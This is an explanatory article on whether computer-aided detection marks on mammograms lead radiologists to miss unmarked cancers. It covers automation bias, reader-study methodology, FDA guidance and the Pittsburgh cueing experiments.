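# Computer-aided detection in mammography and whether highlighted regions cause radiologists to miss unmarked cancers

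## How computer marks are used in reading mammograms

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that analyses a mammogram, an X-ray picture of the breast, and marks regions that may be cancer. A person then reviews the marks and decides how to act on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, approved the first such system in June 1998. The term also covers the artificial intelligence (AI) products now on sale. A mark can help a person notice a cancer they had missed. But the software misses cancers too, and a person who has come to rely on marks may look less carefully at unmarked areas, or may be quicker to dismiss a faint shadow there as harmless.

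### Screening, recall and second readers

Breast screening looks for cancer in women who have no symptoms. The standard examination takes two images of each breast, a craniocaudal view from above and a mediolateral oblique view at an angle from the side. Normal tissue that hides a tumour in one view may not hide it in the other. The reader is usually a radiologist, but in Britain is sometimes a trained radiographer or breast clinician. After examining the images, the reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests or let her wait until her next screen is due. Recalled women have more images taken and sometimes a biopsy, and most turn out not to have cancer.

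Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) report in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* that under 1% of screening mammograms show cancer. The British readers in their study averaged more than 5,000 mammograms a year, and at that rate fewer than 50 in every 5,000 would show cancer.

A radiologist reading mammograms alone misses 16% to 31% of detectable cancers, according to a range cited in *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* (Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker, 2019). Sometimes the reader never notices the lesion, which is the kind of miss CAD was designed to address. In other cases, as Gilbert and colleagues point out, the reader sees the abnormality and dismisses it.

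An older way to reduce missed cancers is double reading, in which two people read every mammogram. Programmes differ in how they settle disagreements. At one of the two centres that Gilbert and colleagues studied, a woman was recalled if either reader voted for it. At the other, readers scored each case from one to five and discussed the borderline ones. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) for an early CAD system, Second Look, attributes a 5–15% gain in sensitivity (the share of cancers that readers recall) to double reading, but adds that few American practices did it. CAD offered them a cheaper alternative to a second reader, and by 2012 they were using it on 83% of digital screening mammograms.

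### From image to mark

Second Look, an early system, used a laser scanner to turn the film into a digital image. Its software then searched the image for masses and for clusters of microcalcifications, which are tiny calcium deposits that show up as bright specks.

To find specks, the program used a filter to intensify small bright spots, then separated them from their background and analysed their shapes. It grouped those with a suspicious shape into clusters, keeping a cluster only if it had more than three specks, each within 3 millimetres of another. To find masses, it applied a different filter to a coarser copy of the image and picked out bright, roughly round areas. It scored each candidate region in proportion to its estimated likelihood of being malignant, then compared all the candidates from the woman's images and kept the most suspicious. The radiologist got a paper printout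 with a rectangle around each suspected cluster and an ellipse around each suspected mass. Other systems used asterisks and triangles, and much of the literature calls these symbols "prompts".

The software marks a region only if its score reaches a chosen threshold. With a lower threshold, it marks more cancers but also more harmless tissue. Makers of the early systems set the threshold low, reasoning that a reader can dismiss a false mark but gets no help from a missing one. In the system that Gilbert and colleagues used, the settings gave a sensitivity of about 85% for masses and 98% for calcifications, with an average of 1.5 false mass marks and 1.0 false calcification marks per four-film case. In *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter on the technology's risks, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues quote a similar average of 2.06 marks per case for an earlier version of the same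 product.

Nearly all of the marks are false because so few of the women have cancer. In a group of 1,000 women, the software would place about 2,000 marks. At most ten of the women would have cancer, so even if the software marked every cancer in both views, at most 20 marks (1%) would be correct, leaving 99% false. Nover, Jagtap and colleagues (2009), in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, cite a study in which radiologists rejected a similar share of the marks they saw, 97.4%.

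Current AI systems learn what cancer looks like from large collections of biopsy-proven examples, and they give the reader more information than a symbol. Transpara 2.1, which the FDA cleared in November 2024, scores each suspicious region from 1 to 100. It also scores the whole examination, either from 1 to 10 or as low, intermediate or elevated risk. Innolitics' *Transpara (2.1.0)*, a republished copy of the FDA file, includes the manufacturer's test results, which show the same trade-off with much better performance. On ordinary digital mammograms, the software correctly located 97.4% of cancers at a threshold that classified 70% of cancer-free examinations as negative. At a stricter threshold, which classified 97% of cancer-free examinations as negative, it located 80.8% of cancers.

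Sensitivity figures like these depend heavily on which cancers are tested. Second Look marked 791 of 930 cancers (85%) on the mammograms that had led to their diagnosis. It marked only 62.7% of a second set of 177 cancers, which radiologists had overlooked on an earlier mammogram and so most needed help finding.

### Read first, then look at the marks

The 1998 system, the ImageChecker M1000, brings regions to the radiologist's attention after the initial reading is complete, to catch "observational oversights", according to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record. Under the procedure in the FDA summary for Second Look, the radiologist reads the films in the usual way, decides whether the woman needs further work-up, and only then checks the printout and looks back at the original films wherever it has a mark. If the printout has no marks, no second look is necessary.

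Under a further rule, in the 1998 label quoted by Alberdi and colleagues, a user "should not be dissuaded from working up a finding" because the device left it unmarked. Nover and colleagues report the same two requirements for digital mammography: radiologists must interpret the images before seeing any marks, and they must not disregard a finding because CAD did not mark it.

Under these rules, the software cannot cause a missed cancer if the first reading is exactly what the reader would have done alone and marks can add recalls but never cancel them. The FDA similarly wrote in 2002 that Second Look does not increase the potential for missed lesions "when Second Look is used as labeled". In the trial behind the FDA's approval, ten radiologists sent 657 of 3,946 women for further work-up on first reading, and 677 after seeing the marks.

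This reasoning assumes that radiologists' first reading, made before they see any marks, is the same as it would be without the computer. In the months before the trial, the same radiologists sent 13.3% of women for work-up. On first reading in the trial, they sent 16.6%. The FDA attributed this shift towards more caution to ordinary variation between periods, but knowing that marks are coming may also change how a radiologist reads.

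The FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2018), a proposal to relax the rules for these devices, lists failure to follow the reading protocol as a risk to health because it "may lead to lower sensitivity". One commenter asked for periodic retraining of users. The FDA rejected this request in its final order, published in the Federal Register as *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), and relied on the label to describe the training and the protocol.

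### Marks on display from the start

The alternative is concurrent reading, in which the software's output is available as soon as the reader opens the case. An early example was PowerLook Tomo Detection, made for tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds a stack of thin slices through the breast. It was meant to save time, because a stack takes longer to read than a flat image. The software picked out up to five suspicious densities per stack and blended them into a flat summary image, without drawing any marks. When the FDA approved it in March 2017, it was the only concurrent CAD product for either flat mammography or tomosynthesis.

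The safety argument is different for concurrent reading, because the radiologist does not form an independent opinion before seeing the marks. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2017) accordingly lists an increase in missed cancers among the product's potential adverse effects, whereas the 2002 document had ruled out such an increase for Second Look. The 2017 document also states that the software does not detect calcifications and may miss some densities, so the reader still has to review the complete set of images.

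Unlike the early systems, Transpara lets the user choose whether to consult it before, during or after reading. The early systems were approved only to direct attention. Transpara is also approved to assess how likely a region is to be malignant, so a reader who is partly reassured by a low score is using information the product is meant to supply. Its label states that decisions should not rest solely on the software's analysis, but does not specify how much reassurance a reader should take from a low score.

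The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document for manufacturers, lists several factors that can alter how well readers perform with CAD, including timing, the number of marks, their size and shape, and what users know about the abnormalities the software can detect. Researchers have since compared different timings directly.

### Two ways for the software to miss a cancer

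CAD leaves a cancer unmarked when it places no marks on the examination or marks only places where the cancer is not. Alberdi and colleagues count both as software errors, and neither is unusual. Among 312 women with cancer for whom Gilbert and colleagues had complete data, the software left 193 cancers unmarked, placing no marks in 108 cases and marking only other places in 85. Most of the 312 women were diagnosed well after the mammogram in question, so many of the tumours were faint or invisible at the time.

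If the computer marks nothing on an examination, the reader may take this to mean that the woman has no cancer in either breast. Marks in the wrong place may draw the reader's attention and time away from the cancer. They can also lead to its detection by chance, if the reader recalls the woman because of a false mark and further tests find the real cancer.

An examination without marks is reassuring for a statistical reason. Suppose that 8 women in 1,000 have cancer, that the software correctly marks 85% of cancers, and that it places at least one mark on 64% of cancer-free examinations, as it did in Gilbert and colleagues' sample. About 1.1% of examinations with a mark then contain a correctly marked cancer, which is only slightly above the 0.8% of all women who have cancer. Among examinations without a mark, the chance of cancer is 0.3% or less. Alberdi and colleagues likewise argue that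 when most marks are false, their absence is more informative than their presence. With Transpara's figures at its more lenient threshold, the chance of cancer in an examination with nothing flagged falls to about 3 in 10,000.

In an examination picked at random, a radiologist who relaxes because the computer marked nothing will nearly always be right that there is no cancer. But once the radiologist has noticed something suspicious, the chance of cancer is already a good deal higher, and the lack of a mark is a much weaker reason to dismiss the finding.

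### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output, or lack of output, instead of one's own examination. The phrase comes from a 1998 study of pilots in a flight simulator by Mosier and colleagues, who divided the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An error of commission is following wrong advice, which in screening means recalling a healthy woman because of a false mark. An error of omission, the kind at issue here, is failing to act because the aid gave no alert, as when a reader does not recall a woman because the software did not mark her cancer.

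Complacency is one explanation for why readers might miss unmarked cancers. The reader becomes less vigilant and relies on the marks instead of searching thoroughly. The human-factors researcher Neville Moray objected that calling this complacency blames the operator when the fault often lies in the tool. Alberdi and colleagues offer two other explanations that involve no lapse of attention. In one, the reader has found something ambiguous and uses the absence of a mark to decide against it. Observers have seen readers do this. They have also heard a reader describe the reverse, saying of a marked region that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go".

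The other explanation concerns the decision threshold, meaning how suspicious a finding must look before the reader recalls the woman. A reader who knows the software's marks will follow may provisionally decide against recall for a borderline finding, expecting the software to mark it if it matters. If no mark appears, that decision stands. The reader has followed every instruction on the label and never reversed a recall, but has failed to recall a woman they would have recalled without the software. Alberdi and colleagues doubt that instructions alone could prevent this.

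### What counts as a miss caused by the software

The software does harm when a reader fails to recall an unmarked cancer that the same reader would have recalled without the software. If the reader would have missed the cancer anyway, the software has only failed to help.

A cancer missed in aided reading does not by itself show that the software caused harm. Single readers miss many cancers unaided, and the ones that software leaves unmarked are often faint, which makes them hard for people to see as well. The recall rate for unmarked cancers would therefore be low even if the marks had no influence on readers. A clinic cannot tell afterwards whether the marks contributed to a miss, because it sees only the reading that took place. This also limits what can be concluded from the FDA's observation, in its Federal Register order, that it had received no adverse-event reports about these devices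 in ten years. A reader who misses an unmarked cancer has no reason to suspect the software or file a report.

Harm to unmarked cancers is also a separate matter from whether CAD helps on balance. Write *s* for the share of cancers that the software marks, *g* for the rise in the recall rate of marked cancers when readers use it, and *l* for the fall in the recall rate of unmarked ones. The overall change in readers' sensitivity is

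*s* × *g* − (1 − *s*) × *l*.

If the software marks 85% of cancers (*s* = 85%), a gain of 3 percentage points on marked cancers offsets a loss of 17 points on unmarked ones. A study that reported only the average change across all cancers would find no effect.

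## How reader studies test whether marks cause misses

To measure how much the marks harm detection of unmarked cancers, a researcher needs to know how often readers recall the same cancers with and without the software. The effect of the marks is the aided sensitivity minus the unaided sensitivity. If readers recall 50% of unmarked cancers unaided and 42% aided, the effect is −8 percentage points, and the loss *l* in the net-effect formula is 8.

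Most of the evidence comes from reader studies, in which several readers interpret a fixed set of cases and the researchers already know which cases contain cancer. The researchers run the software on every case and sort the cancers into marked and unmarked. They use the same two groups to analyze the unaided readings, even though the readers saw no marks.

### What an average can hide

Overall sensitivity stays the same when the loss on unmarked cancers equals *g* × *s* / (1 − *s*), where *g* is the gain on marked cancers and *s* is the share of cancers marked. With *s* at 85%, each point of gain offsets a loss of 5.7 points. The ratio rises steeply as software marks more cancers. At 97.4%, the share Transpara marked at its more lenient threshold, a gain of 1 point offsets a loss of 37. Far fewer women then have an unmarked cancer, but overall sensitivity is almost useless for detecting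 harm to them.

For *CAD in mammography* (2008), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues went back to paper reports in which 50 British readers had recorded what they saw on the same mammograms with and without marks. In 45 of the less obvious cancer cases, an expert radiologist had identified 82 signs of cancer, and the software had correctly marked 48 of them. When readers could see the marks, they were 2.0 percentage points more likely to rate a correctly marked sign as suspicious and 3.7 points less likely to do so for the other 34. Both changes were statistically significant. Across all 82 signs, the likelihood fell by an average of 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant. The formula, which weights each change by its share of the signs, gives the same result: 0.585 × 2.0 − 0.415 × 3.7 = −0.4.

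The net effect depends on the mix of cancers in the study. If the software had marked 85% of the signs and readers had reacted the same way, the net effect would have been a gain of 1.1 points. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues recommend calculating the effect separately for different classes of reader and case, then weighting each class by how common it is in the clinic. Otherwise, a study's overall average may poorly predict the effect in the clinic.

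### Reading the same cases twice

In a crossover study, each reader interprets every case once with the software and once without. The FDA describes a version in which the researcher randomly splits the cases in half. Readers see one half with marks and the other without, and the halves are swapped in a second session. If readers are more tired or more practised in one session, this affects both conditions equally. A washout period between sessions gives readers time to forget the cases. The FDA recommends at least four weeks, and possibly longer.

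A crossover study can detect a less careful first look in the aided condition, because readers in the unaided condition know that no marks will follow. Its main weakness is that readers are inconsistent from one session to the next. In the British reports, readers recalled a woman with cancer because of the wrong area 196 times in each condition, but only 78 of these combinations of reader and cancer were the same in both. The marks may explain some of the changes, but since the total was the same, much of this was probably ordinary inconsistency.

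A single case of a reader recalling a cancer unaided but missing it aided is therefore weak evidence of harm. Researchers have to count changes in both directions. If readers recalled a cancer only without the marks 60 times and only with them 40 times, the evidence of harm is the difference of 20. McNemar's test, a standard statistical test for paired decisions, checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

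### Using separate groups of readers

Another option is to give the same cases to two groups of readers, one with marks and one without, as researchers at City University in London did in two follow-up experiments. Nobody sees a case twice, so memory cannot affect the results. But any difference in skill between the groups will look like an effect of the marks. Random assignment helps, but two small groups can still differ by chance.

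A randomised trial in ordinary screening avoids the artificial setting of a reader study, but it needs a very large number of women. If 8 women in 1,000 have cancer and the software leaves 15% of cancers unmarked, a trial will include about 1.2 unmarked cancers per 1,000 women. Each arm would need about 83,000 women to include 100 unmarked cancers. The FDA accepts reader studies as a possible substitute partly because trials of rare diseases can be impractical.

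### Adding the marks in the same sitting

In a sequential study, the reader records a decision without the software, then looks at the marks and records a second decision. This takes one session, and because the two decisions are minutes apart, they are unlikely to differ just because the reader is inconsistent. Readers also use the software much as manufacturers intended for the early systems.

A reader who knows marks are coming may search less carefully or leave borderline findings to the software. The first decision is then worse than the one the same reader would have made alone, and the study cannot measure the difference. The invented figures below show what can happen when expecting marks lowers sensitivity on the first look by 10 points.

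| | Reading alone | First look, expecting marks | After seeing marks | Change the study reports | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked cancers | 80% | 70% | 85% | +15 points | +5 points |
| Unmarked cancers | 60% | 50% | 50% | 0 points | −10 points |

The study overstates the benefit of the marks and fails to detect their harm. If readers follow the rule that marks may add recalls but never cancel them, a sequential study cannot show a drop in detection of unmarked cancers, however the marks affect the first look.

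The FDA warns that readers may "undercall" the unaided reading, which makes the software look more helpful than it is. It suggests randomly choosing some cases to be read only unaided, and telling the reader which ones only after the first decision. A reader who may get no marks has more reason to take that decision seriously. But if marks follow most of the time, the reader still expects them, so the remedy probably reduces the bias without removing it. The FDA treats undercalling as a flaw in the study, but if readers also do it in the clinic, it causes missed cancers.

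A sequential study also gives the reader extra time with each case, so some of the improvement after the marks appear may come from looking twice rather than from the marks.

### Allowing for variation among readers and cases

If 50 readers each interpret nine unmarked cancers, they produce 450 readings, but the readings are not independent. A cancer that is faint to one reader is usually faint to the rest, and a skilled reader tends to do well on all nine. Treating the readings as independent makes the result look far more certain than it is.

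Multireader multicase (MRMC) analysis deals with this by estimating how much of the variation comes from readers and how much from cases. Suppose that *R* readers each interpret *C* cancers with and without marks, and let *D* be the average difference. In a simple model, the uncertainty in *D* is

variance of *D* = *V*₁ / *R* + *V*₂ / *C* + *V*₃ / (*R* × *C*).

Here *V*₁ is how much the marks' effect varies from one reader to another, *V*₂ is how much it varies from one cancer to another, and *V*₃ is the remaining variation, including each reader's inconsistency.

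Recruiting more readers shrinks the first and third terms but not the second. This is a serious limitation for studying unmarked cancers, because most test sets contain so few. If the software marks 85% of the cancers in a set of 60, only nine are unmarked. If the effect of the marks varies among cancers with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error would be 20 / √9, or 6.7 points, even with an unlimited number of readers. The margin of error would then be about 13 points either way, so the study could easily fail to detect a 10-point loss.

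The FDA recommends multi-reader, multi-case (MRMC) analysis for all these studies. It notes that having every reader interpret every case gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases, but it accepts other designs where this is impractical.

### Scoring the woman or the location

Researchers must also decide what counts as finding a cancer. With case scoring, a reader succeeds by recalling a woman who has cancer, for whatever reason. With location scoring, the reader must also identify the cancer itself.

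In the British reports, Alberdi and colleagues found that about 13.5% of recals for the less obvious cancers were based on the wrong area, both with and without marks. In such cases, further tests might still find the tumour, or they might focus on healthy tissue and miss it.

Suppose the software misses a cancer in the right breast and puts a false mark on the left. A reader who would have noticed the cancer unaided now overlooks it, but recalls the woman because of the mark. Case scoring still counts the recall as correct because she has cancer, while location scoring counts a miss. When software marks the wrong places, case scoring can understate how much the marks distract readers from unmarked cancers. But case scoring is closer to what matters for the woman, since a recall for the wrong reason may still lead to a diagnosis.

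Location scoring needs a rule for deciding whether the reader's mark matches the cancer. The FDA's examples include measuring how much the two areas overlap, checking whether the centre of one lies inside the other, and asking separate reviewers to judge. The agency asks manufacturers to set the rule before the study begins. For the British reports, Alberdi and colleagues traced the software's marks and the expert's outlines onto a transparent sheet, then laid it over each reader's diagram. They caution that a different rule could have made the 13.5% figure larger or smaller.

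### Harder cancers and artificial test sets

Some published studies compare marked and unmarked cancers only in aided readings. Suppose that aided readers recall 85% of marked cancers and 50% of unmarked ones, a gap of 35 points. If unaided readers recall 82% and 52% of the same two groups, there is a 30-point gap even without the marks, because the unmarked cancers are harder to see. The marks then reduce recall of unmarked cancers by only 2 points. In a handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues describe a strong correlation between the software's errors and readers' errors in the British data. They attribute it partly to this shared difficulty and partly to the influence of the marks.

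Selecting cancers by how readers performed on them causes a different problem. If a researcher takes only the cancers that a reader recalled unaided and counts how many the same reader missed aided, the result will nearly always look like a loss. The reader will change their mind about some cancers, and the selection excludes those they missed unaided but might recall aided. This is regression towards the mean. To avoid it, Alberdi and colleagues rated the difficulty of each sign of cancer using the aided and unaided readings together.

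Enriched test sets, which contain far more cancers than ordinary screening, can also change how people read. The FDA warns that readers may read differently if they realise cancer is common in the set, and that they know their answers won't affect any patient's care. In an experiment by Evans and colleagues, readers missed substantially more cancers when cases were mixed into their ordinary work than when the same cases appeared in a laboratory set where half the cases showed cancer.

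Enrichment also changes how much a reader should trust an examination without marks. In the earlier example from ordinary screening, the chance of cancer in such an examination was at most 0.3%. With the same software and a test set where a third of the women have cancer, it could be as high as 17%. Readers who realise this have good reason to be more suspicious of unmarked examinations than they would be at work, and the study may then underestimate the harm. The study will measure the effect more accurately if readers keep their usual habits.

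A researcher could fill the test set with unmarked cancers to have enough of them to study, but readers may notice that the software keeps missing cancers and stop trusting it. The FDA advises manufacturers against choosing cases according to how the software performed on them. This is sensible for a study of a product's overall benefit, because such selection could make the product look much better or worse than it is. However, studies that follow the advice will usually contain very few unmarked cancers.

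### Changes in the decision threshold

A reader who becomes more reluctant to recall anyone will miss more unmarked cancers, even if they examine the whole image as carefully as before. Researchers can't distinguish this from neglect of unmarked areas by measuring sensitivity alone.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical model for decisions like these, shows how large the effect can be. It represents the reader's suspicion as a number that tends to be higher when cancer is present. In the simplest version, the numbers for women with and without cancer form two bell curves of equal width, and the reader recalls anyone above a threshold. A reader might recall 70% of women with cancer and 5% of women without it. If that reader raises the threshold until they recall only 3% of women without cancer, the model predicts that their sensitivity will drop to 61%, even though their ability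 to tell cancer from normal tissue has not changed.

Researchers often plot a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve to tell whether readers are overlooking cancers or applying a stricter threshold for recall. The curve shows the sensitivity a reader would achieve at each rate of false recalls. A stricter threshold moves the reader to a different point on the same curve, whereas overlooking cancers that would otherwise have seemed suspicious lowers the curve. To draw it, researchers ask readers to decide on recall and also rate their suspicion on a scale, often with as many as 100 points.

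Alberdi and colleagues cite two studies, one of them their own, in which readers using CAD recalled fewer unmarked cancers but also had higher specificity. A stricter threshold for recall could therefore explain part of the drop in recalled cancers. If the marks caused readers to adopt that threshold, the marks still caused those misses, but telling readers to search more thoroughly would do little to prevent them.

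### Tracking where readers look

Eye tracking can help researchers tell whether a reader overlooked a cancer or saw it and dismissed it, which recall decisions do not show. A typical eye tracker shines infrared light on the eye and uses the reflection to work out where the person is looking. It records fixations, which are pauses of about a tenth of a second or longer, and saccades, which are the rapid eye movements between them.

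Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019), in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, describe an early experiment by Kundel and Nodine, who tracked radiologists searching chest X-rays for lung nodules. Kundel and Nodine divided the misses into three classes:

- **Search error:** the radiologist never looked at the nodule. These made up about 30% of misses.
- **Recognition error:** the radiologist looked within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, but for less than 600 milliseconds (about 25%).
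- **Decision error:** the radiologist looked there for longer than 600 milliseconds and still did not report it (about 45%).

These classes could help distinguish the explanations for automation bias in mammography. If marks lead readers to neglect the rest of the image, search errors should increase among unmarked cancers. If readers use the absence of a mark to dismiss something they noticed, decision errors should increase. The comparison has to use the number of each type of error per cancer, because one type's share of misses can grow simply because another type became less common.

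Studies usually report how many times the eye stops in an area, how long it stays and how often it returns. Some also measure the length of saccades or changes in pupil size, which increases with mental effort. None of these measures records thought directly. A long fixation may mean that an area is hard to interpret, that it contains useful information or that the reader is planning where to look next.

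The boundaries between the classes are also approximate. In a follow-up to the chest X-ray work, looking for longer than 300 milliseconds did not improve recognition of nodules, but it did make decisions about them more accurate. Expert readers can form an impression of a whole mammogram before searching it, so a cancer they never looked at directly may still have influenced them.

Radiologists sometimes report one lesion and miss a second. Brunyé and colleagues cite work that challenges the long-held assumption that these radiologists stop searching too soon. In that work, finding one lung nodule did not stop radiologists from detecting others, but did affect whether they reported them. A false mark away from a cancer on a mammogram could likewise change what a reader reports without changing where they look.

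### What the FDA asks manufacturers to test

The FDA's September 2022 guidance on these studies, still listed as final in July 2026, is not binding. It recommends including a summary of the ROC curve in the main analysis and reporting sensitivity and specificity as secondary results. It also recommends that manufacturers calculate sensitivity and specificity from explicit recall decisions rather than infer them from suspicion ratings. The usual comparison is with unaided reading, but software designed as a second reader can also be compared with double reading by two clinicians.

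The FDA also asks for results broken down by factors that could alter the software's effect. Its examples include lesion type, size and location, and the imaging equipment, but not whether the software marked the cancer. Manufacturers do not need enough cases for a statistically significant result in each subgroup unless they make a specific claim about it. A manufacturer could follow these recommendations and show that average performance improved without reporting how readers did on unmarked cancers.

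The guidance excludes some current AI products, such as MammoScreen 2.0, a mammography product cleared in November 2021 (FDA, 2021), because the FDA classifies them as combined detection and diagnosis software. The FDA tells manufacturers of these devices to contact it about what evidence they need. The agency put final guidance on AI-enabled devices in general on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that AI was again among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027.

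On 1 April 2026 the FDA refused to exempt this kind of software from review before sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. In October 2025 it had received a petition from the company Harrison.ai to exempt several types of radiology software under certain conditions. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency had put every application in one category of CAD on hold over several years, for reasons that included deficiencies in test methods or results. Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists would readily notice changes that made the software less safe or effective. The FDA disagreed, because a radiologist may not learn whether a patient has the disease until after the software has contributed to a misdiagnosis.

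## The Pittsburgh experiments with accurate and inaccurate marks

The cancers that commercial software leaves unmarked tend to be hard for people to see as well, which makes it difficult to tell whether radiologists miss them because of the marks elsewhere. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh avoided this problem by choosing which abnormalities to mark. Krupinski and colleagues had earlier found that marks on chest X-rays made radiologists substantially worse at detecting unmarked lung nodules. To find out whether the same happens in mammography, Zheng and colleagues (2001), in *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*, showed seven radiologists the same mammograms with accurate marks, inaccurate marks and no marks.

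Gur (2005) reproduced the counts for each reader in *Remote Patient Management in a Mammographic Screening Environment in Underserved Areas*, a report to the US Army. These counts allow a closer look at the answer.

### Setting the quality of the marks

The 85 abnormal cases in the 120-case test set contained 57 masses and 38 clusters of microcalcifications. Of these 95 abnormalities, 66 were cancers and 29 were benign, so the results concern unmarked abnormalities in general, not only cancers. Readers found the cancers somewhat more often than the benign lesions, but the marks had similar effects on both.

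The researchers wanted difficult cases, so they started with abnormal cases in which their own software had given the abnormality a low score, and normal cases in which it had given a harmless area a high score. Two experienced observers then chose the final set by eye.

The software had picked out all 95 abnormalities as candidates. For the "90%" conditions, a program randomly chose 85 of them to mark and left 10 unmarked. For the "50%" conditions, it marked 48 and left 47 unmarked. The false marks were the software's own false detections, added in order from the most suspicious score down. Readers saw an average of either 0.5 or 2.0 false marks per image. Combining the two marking rates with the two false-mark rates gave four conditions, and a fifth had no marks.

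The commercial system Gilbert and colleagues used placed about 0.6 false marks per image, which is close to the lower rate and less than a third of the higher rate. The sensitivity of the group's own software fell between the two settings. Zheng, Leader and colleagues (2004) reported in *Computer-aided detection schemes* that it marked 66% of mass regions, with 0.4 false marks per image.

Each radiologist read every case under all five conditions, in 20 sessions of 30 cases. They waited at least 10 days, and 48 days on average, before seeing the same case again. The order of the conditions varied between radiologists, and Zheng and colleagues found no sign that performance changed as the cases became more familiar.

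Reading was concurrent, meaning the marks were on the screen when the reader opened a case. The reader could then hide or restore them. Readers clicked on the centre of anything suspicious, then rated how likely it was to be a real abnormality and how likely it was to be malignant.

### Good marks helped and poor marks hurt

To compare the conditions, the researchers plotted the share of abnormalities that readers found against the number of false detections per image. This plot is a free-response ROC curve, a version of the ROC curve that scores the locations readers report and allows several per image.

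The most accurate marks, with 90% sensitivity and 0.5 false marks per image, improved readers' performance compared with reading without marks. Performance fell as the marks became less accurate, and with the least accurate marks it could be lower than without marks. All these differences were statistically significant.

The effect of the marks also depended on the type of abnormality. Readers found about 60% of calcification clusters with no marks or the 50% marks, and about 75% with the 90% marks. For masses, the number of false marks mattered more than the share of real masses marked. This may be because most of the false marks were for masses (1.55 of the 2.0 per image at the higher setting).

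The results also depended on how cautious the readers were. When they reported only areas they felt confident about, marks of any quality made little difference. As they began to report less suspicious areas, the difference between their results with good and poor marks grew. When they reported even the least suspicious areas, poor marks still raised the share of abnormalities found, because the marks highlighted some that readers would never have reported unaided.

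The statistical model included the reader as a factor but did not treat the seven readers as a sample from a wider population of radiologists. Its significance tests therefore give little indication of how much another group might differ. All seven readers showed the same trends, which is somewhat reassuring.

### Misses in unmarked areas

The table shows how many unmarked abnormalities the average reader missed. The last column counts the missed abnormalities that the same reader had found when reading without marks.

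| Abnormalities marked | False marks per image | Unmarked abnormalities | Missed | Missed, but found without marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 10 | 5.7 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 10 | 5.7 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 47 | 14.4 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 47 | 18.0 | 5.7 |

Zheng and colleagues concluded that less sensitive marks significantly increased misses in unmarked areas. Misses rose from 5.7 to at least 14.4, but the less sensitive marks also left nearly five times as many abnormalities unmarked. The share of unmarked abnormalities that radiologists missed fell from 57% to 31% at the lower rate of false marks.

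That fall is not evidence that poor marks made readers more careful, because the 10 abnormalities left unmarked in the 90% conditions seem to have been unusually hard to detect. The average reader missed 5.7 of them, and had also missed 5.3 of those 5.7 when reading without any marks. Random selection makes marked and unmarked abnormalities equally difficult on average, but a single sample of 10 can easily be harder or easier than the rest.

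A fairer comparison is between the two 50% conditions, which both left 47 abnormalities unmarked. With four times as many false marks, average misses rose from 14.4 to 18.0 (31% to 38%), though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). The misses in the last column nearly doubled, from 3.0 to 5.7, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.03). Readers are inconsistent in both conditions, so inconsistency alone should not explain the increase. This increase is the experiment's best evidence that false marks make readers miss abnormalities elsewhere.

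The evidence that marks do harm compared with no marks is weaker. The last column counts only losses, and the researchers did not report how many unmarked abnormalities readers found only with marks on the screen. The net loss in the 50% conditions was therefore at most 3.0 of 47 abnormalities (6 percentage points) with few false marks and 5.7 of 47 (12 points) with many, and it could have been much smaller.

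The marked abnormalities give a rough idea of how often readers change their minds. In the 50% conditions, the average reader missed between 4.6 and 4.9 of the 48 marked abnormalities, or about 10%, despite having found them without marks. The equivalent figures for unmarked abnormalities were 6% with few false marks and 12% with many. Ordinary inconsistency could account for most of these reversals.

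### One reader who ignored the marked regions

In a follow-up experiment, Poller, Zheng and colleagues (2002) examined the unmarked areas separately (*Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms*). They used a test set with the same numbers of masses and clusters, and the same five conditions, as the earlier experiment. One radiologist ignored every marked region and reported only what looked suspicious in the rest of the image.

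This reader found 76% of the abnormalities without marks, but between 43% and 60% of the unmarked ones when marks were on the screen, depending on the condition. Raising false marks from 0.5 to 2 per image reduced this percentage further. Both effects were statistically significant.

This loss is much larger than the seven-reader experiment allows for. Complacency is an unlikely explanation, because the reader's whole task was to search the unmarked areas, and leaving the work to the software would have gained nothing. The marks may have distracted the reader, who had to look at each one to know what to ignore. Or the reader may have assumed that the software had already marked most of the real abnormalities, and become more reluctant to report anything else.

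With only one reader, though, there is no way to separate the effect of the marks from that person's habits. Radiologists varied a great deal in the earlier experiment. With the poorest marks, one missed 13 of the 47 unmarked abnormalities and another missed 25. The instruction to ignore marked regions was also artificial, because radiologists at work have to assess those regions too.

The number of abnormalities was also small. When 90% were marked, only about 10 were unmarked, so each one found or missed changes the result by 10 points. If the true detection rate were 60%, the margin of error would be about 30 points. The lowest result, 43%, must come from a condition in which 50% were marked, because no whole number out of 10 gives 43%, but 20 out of 47 does. Its margin of error is about 14 points, so it is still well below 76%.

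The 76% figure appears to cover all 95 abnormalities, while the figures for the marked conditions cover only the abnormalities left unmarked. If so, the comparison has a further weakness. This should matter little when 47 randomly chosen abnormalities were left unmarked, but when only 10 were, the chance selection of those 10 could produce much of the difference from 76%.

Poller and colleagues warned that, with poor software, lower detection in unmarked areas might cancel out the gains in marked ones. By the net-effect formula, if the software marks half of all cancers, detection of marked cancers must rise by one percentage point to offset each point lost on unmarked cancers.

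### Finding an abnormality and judging it

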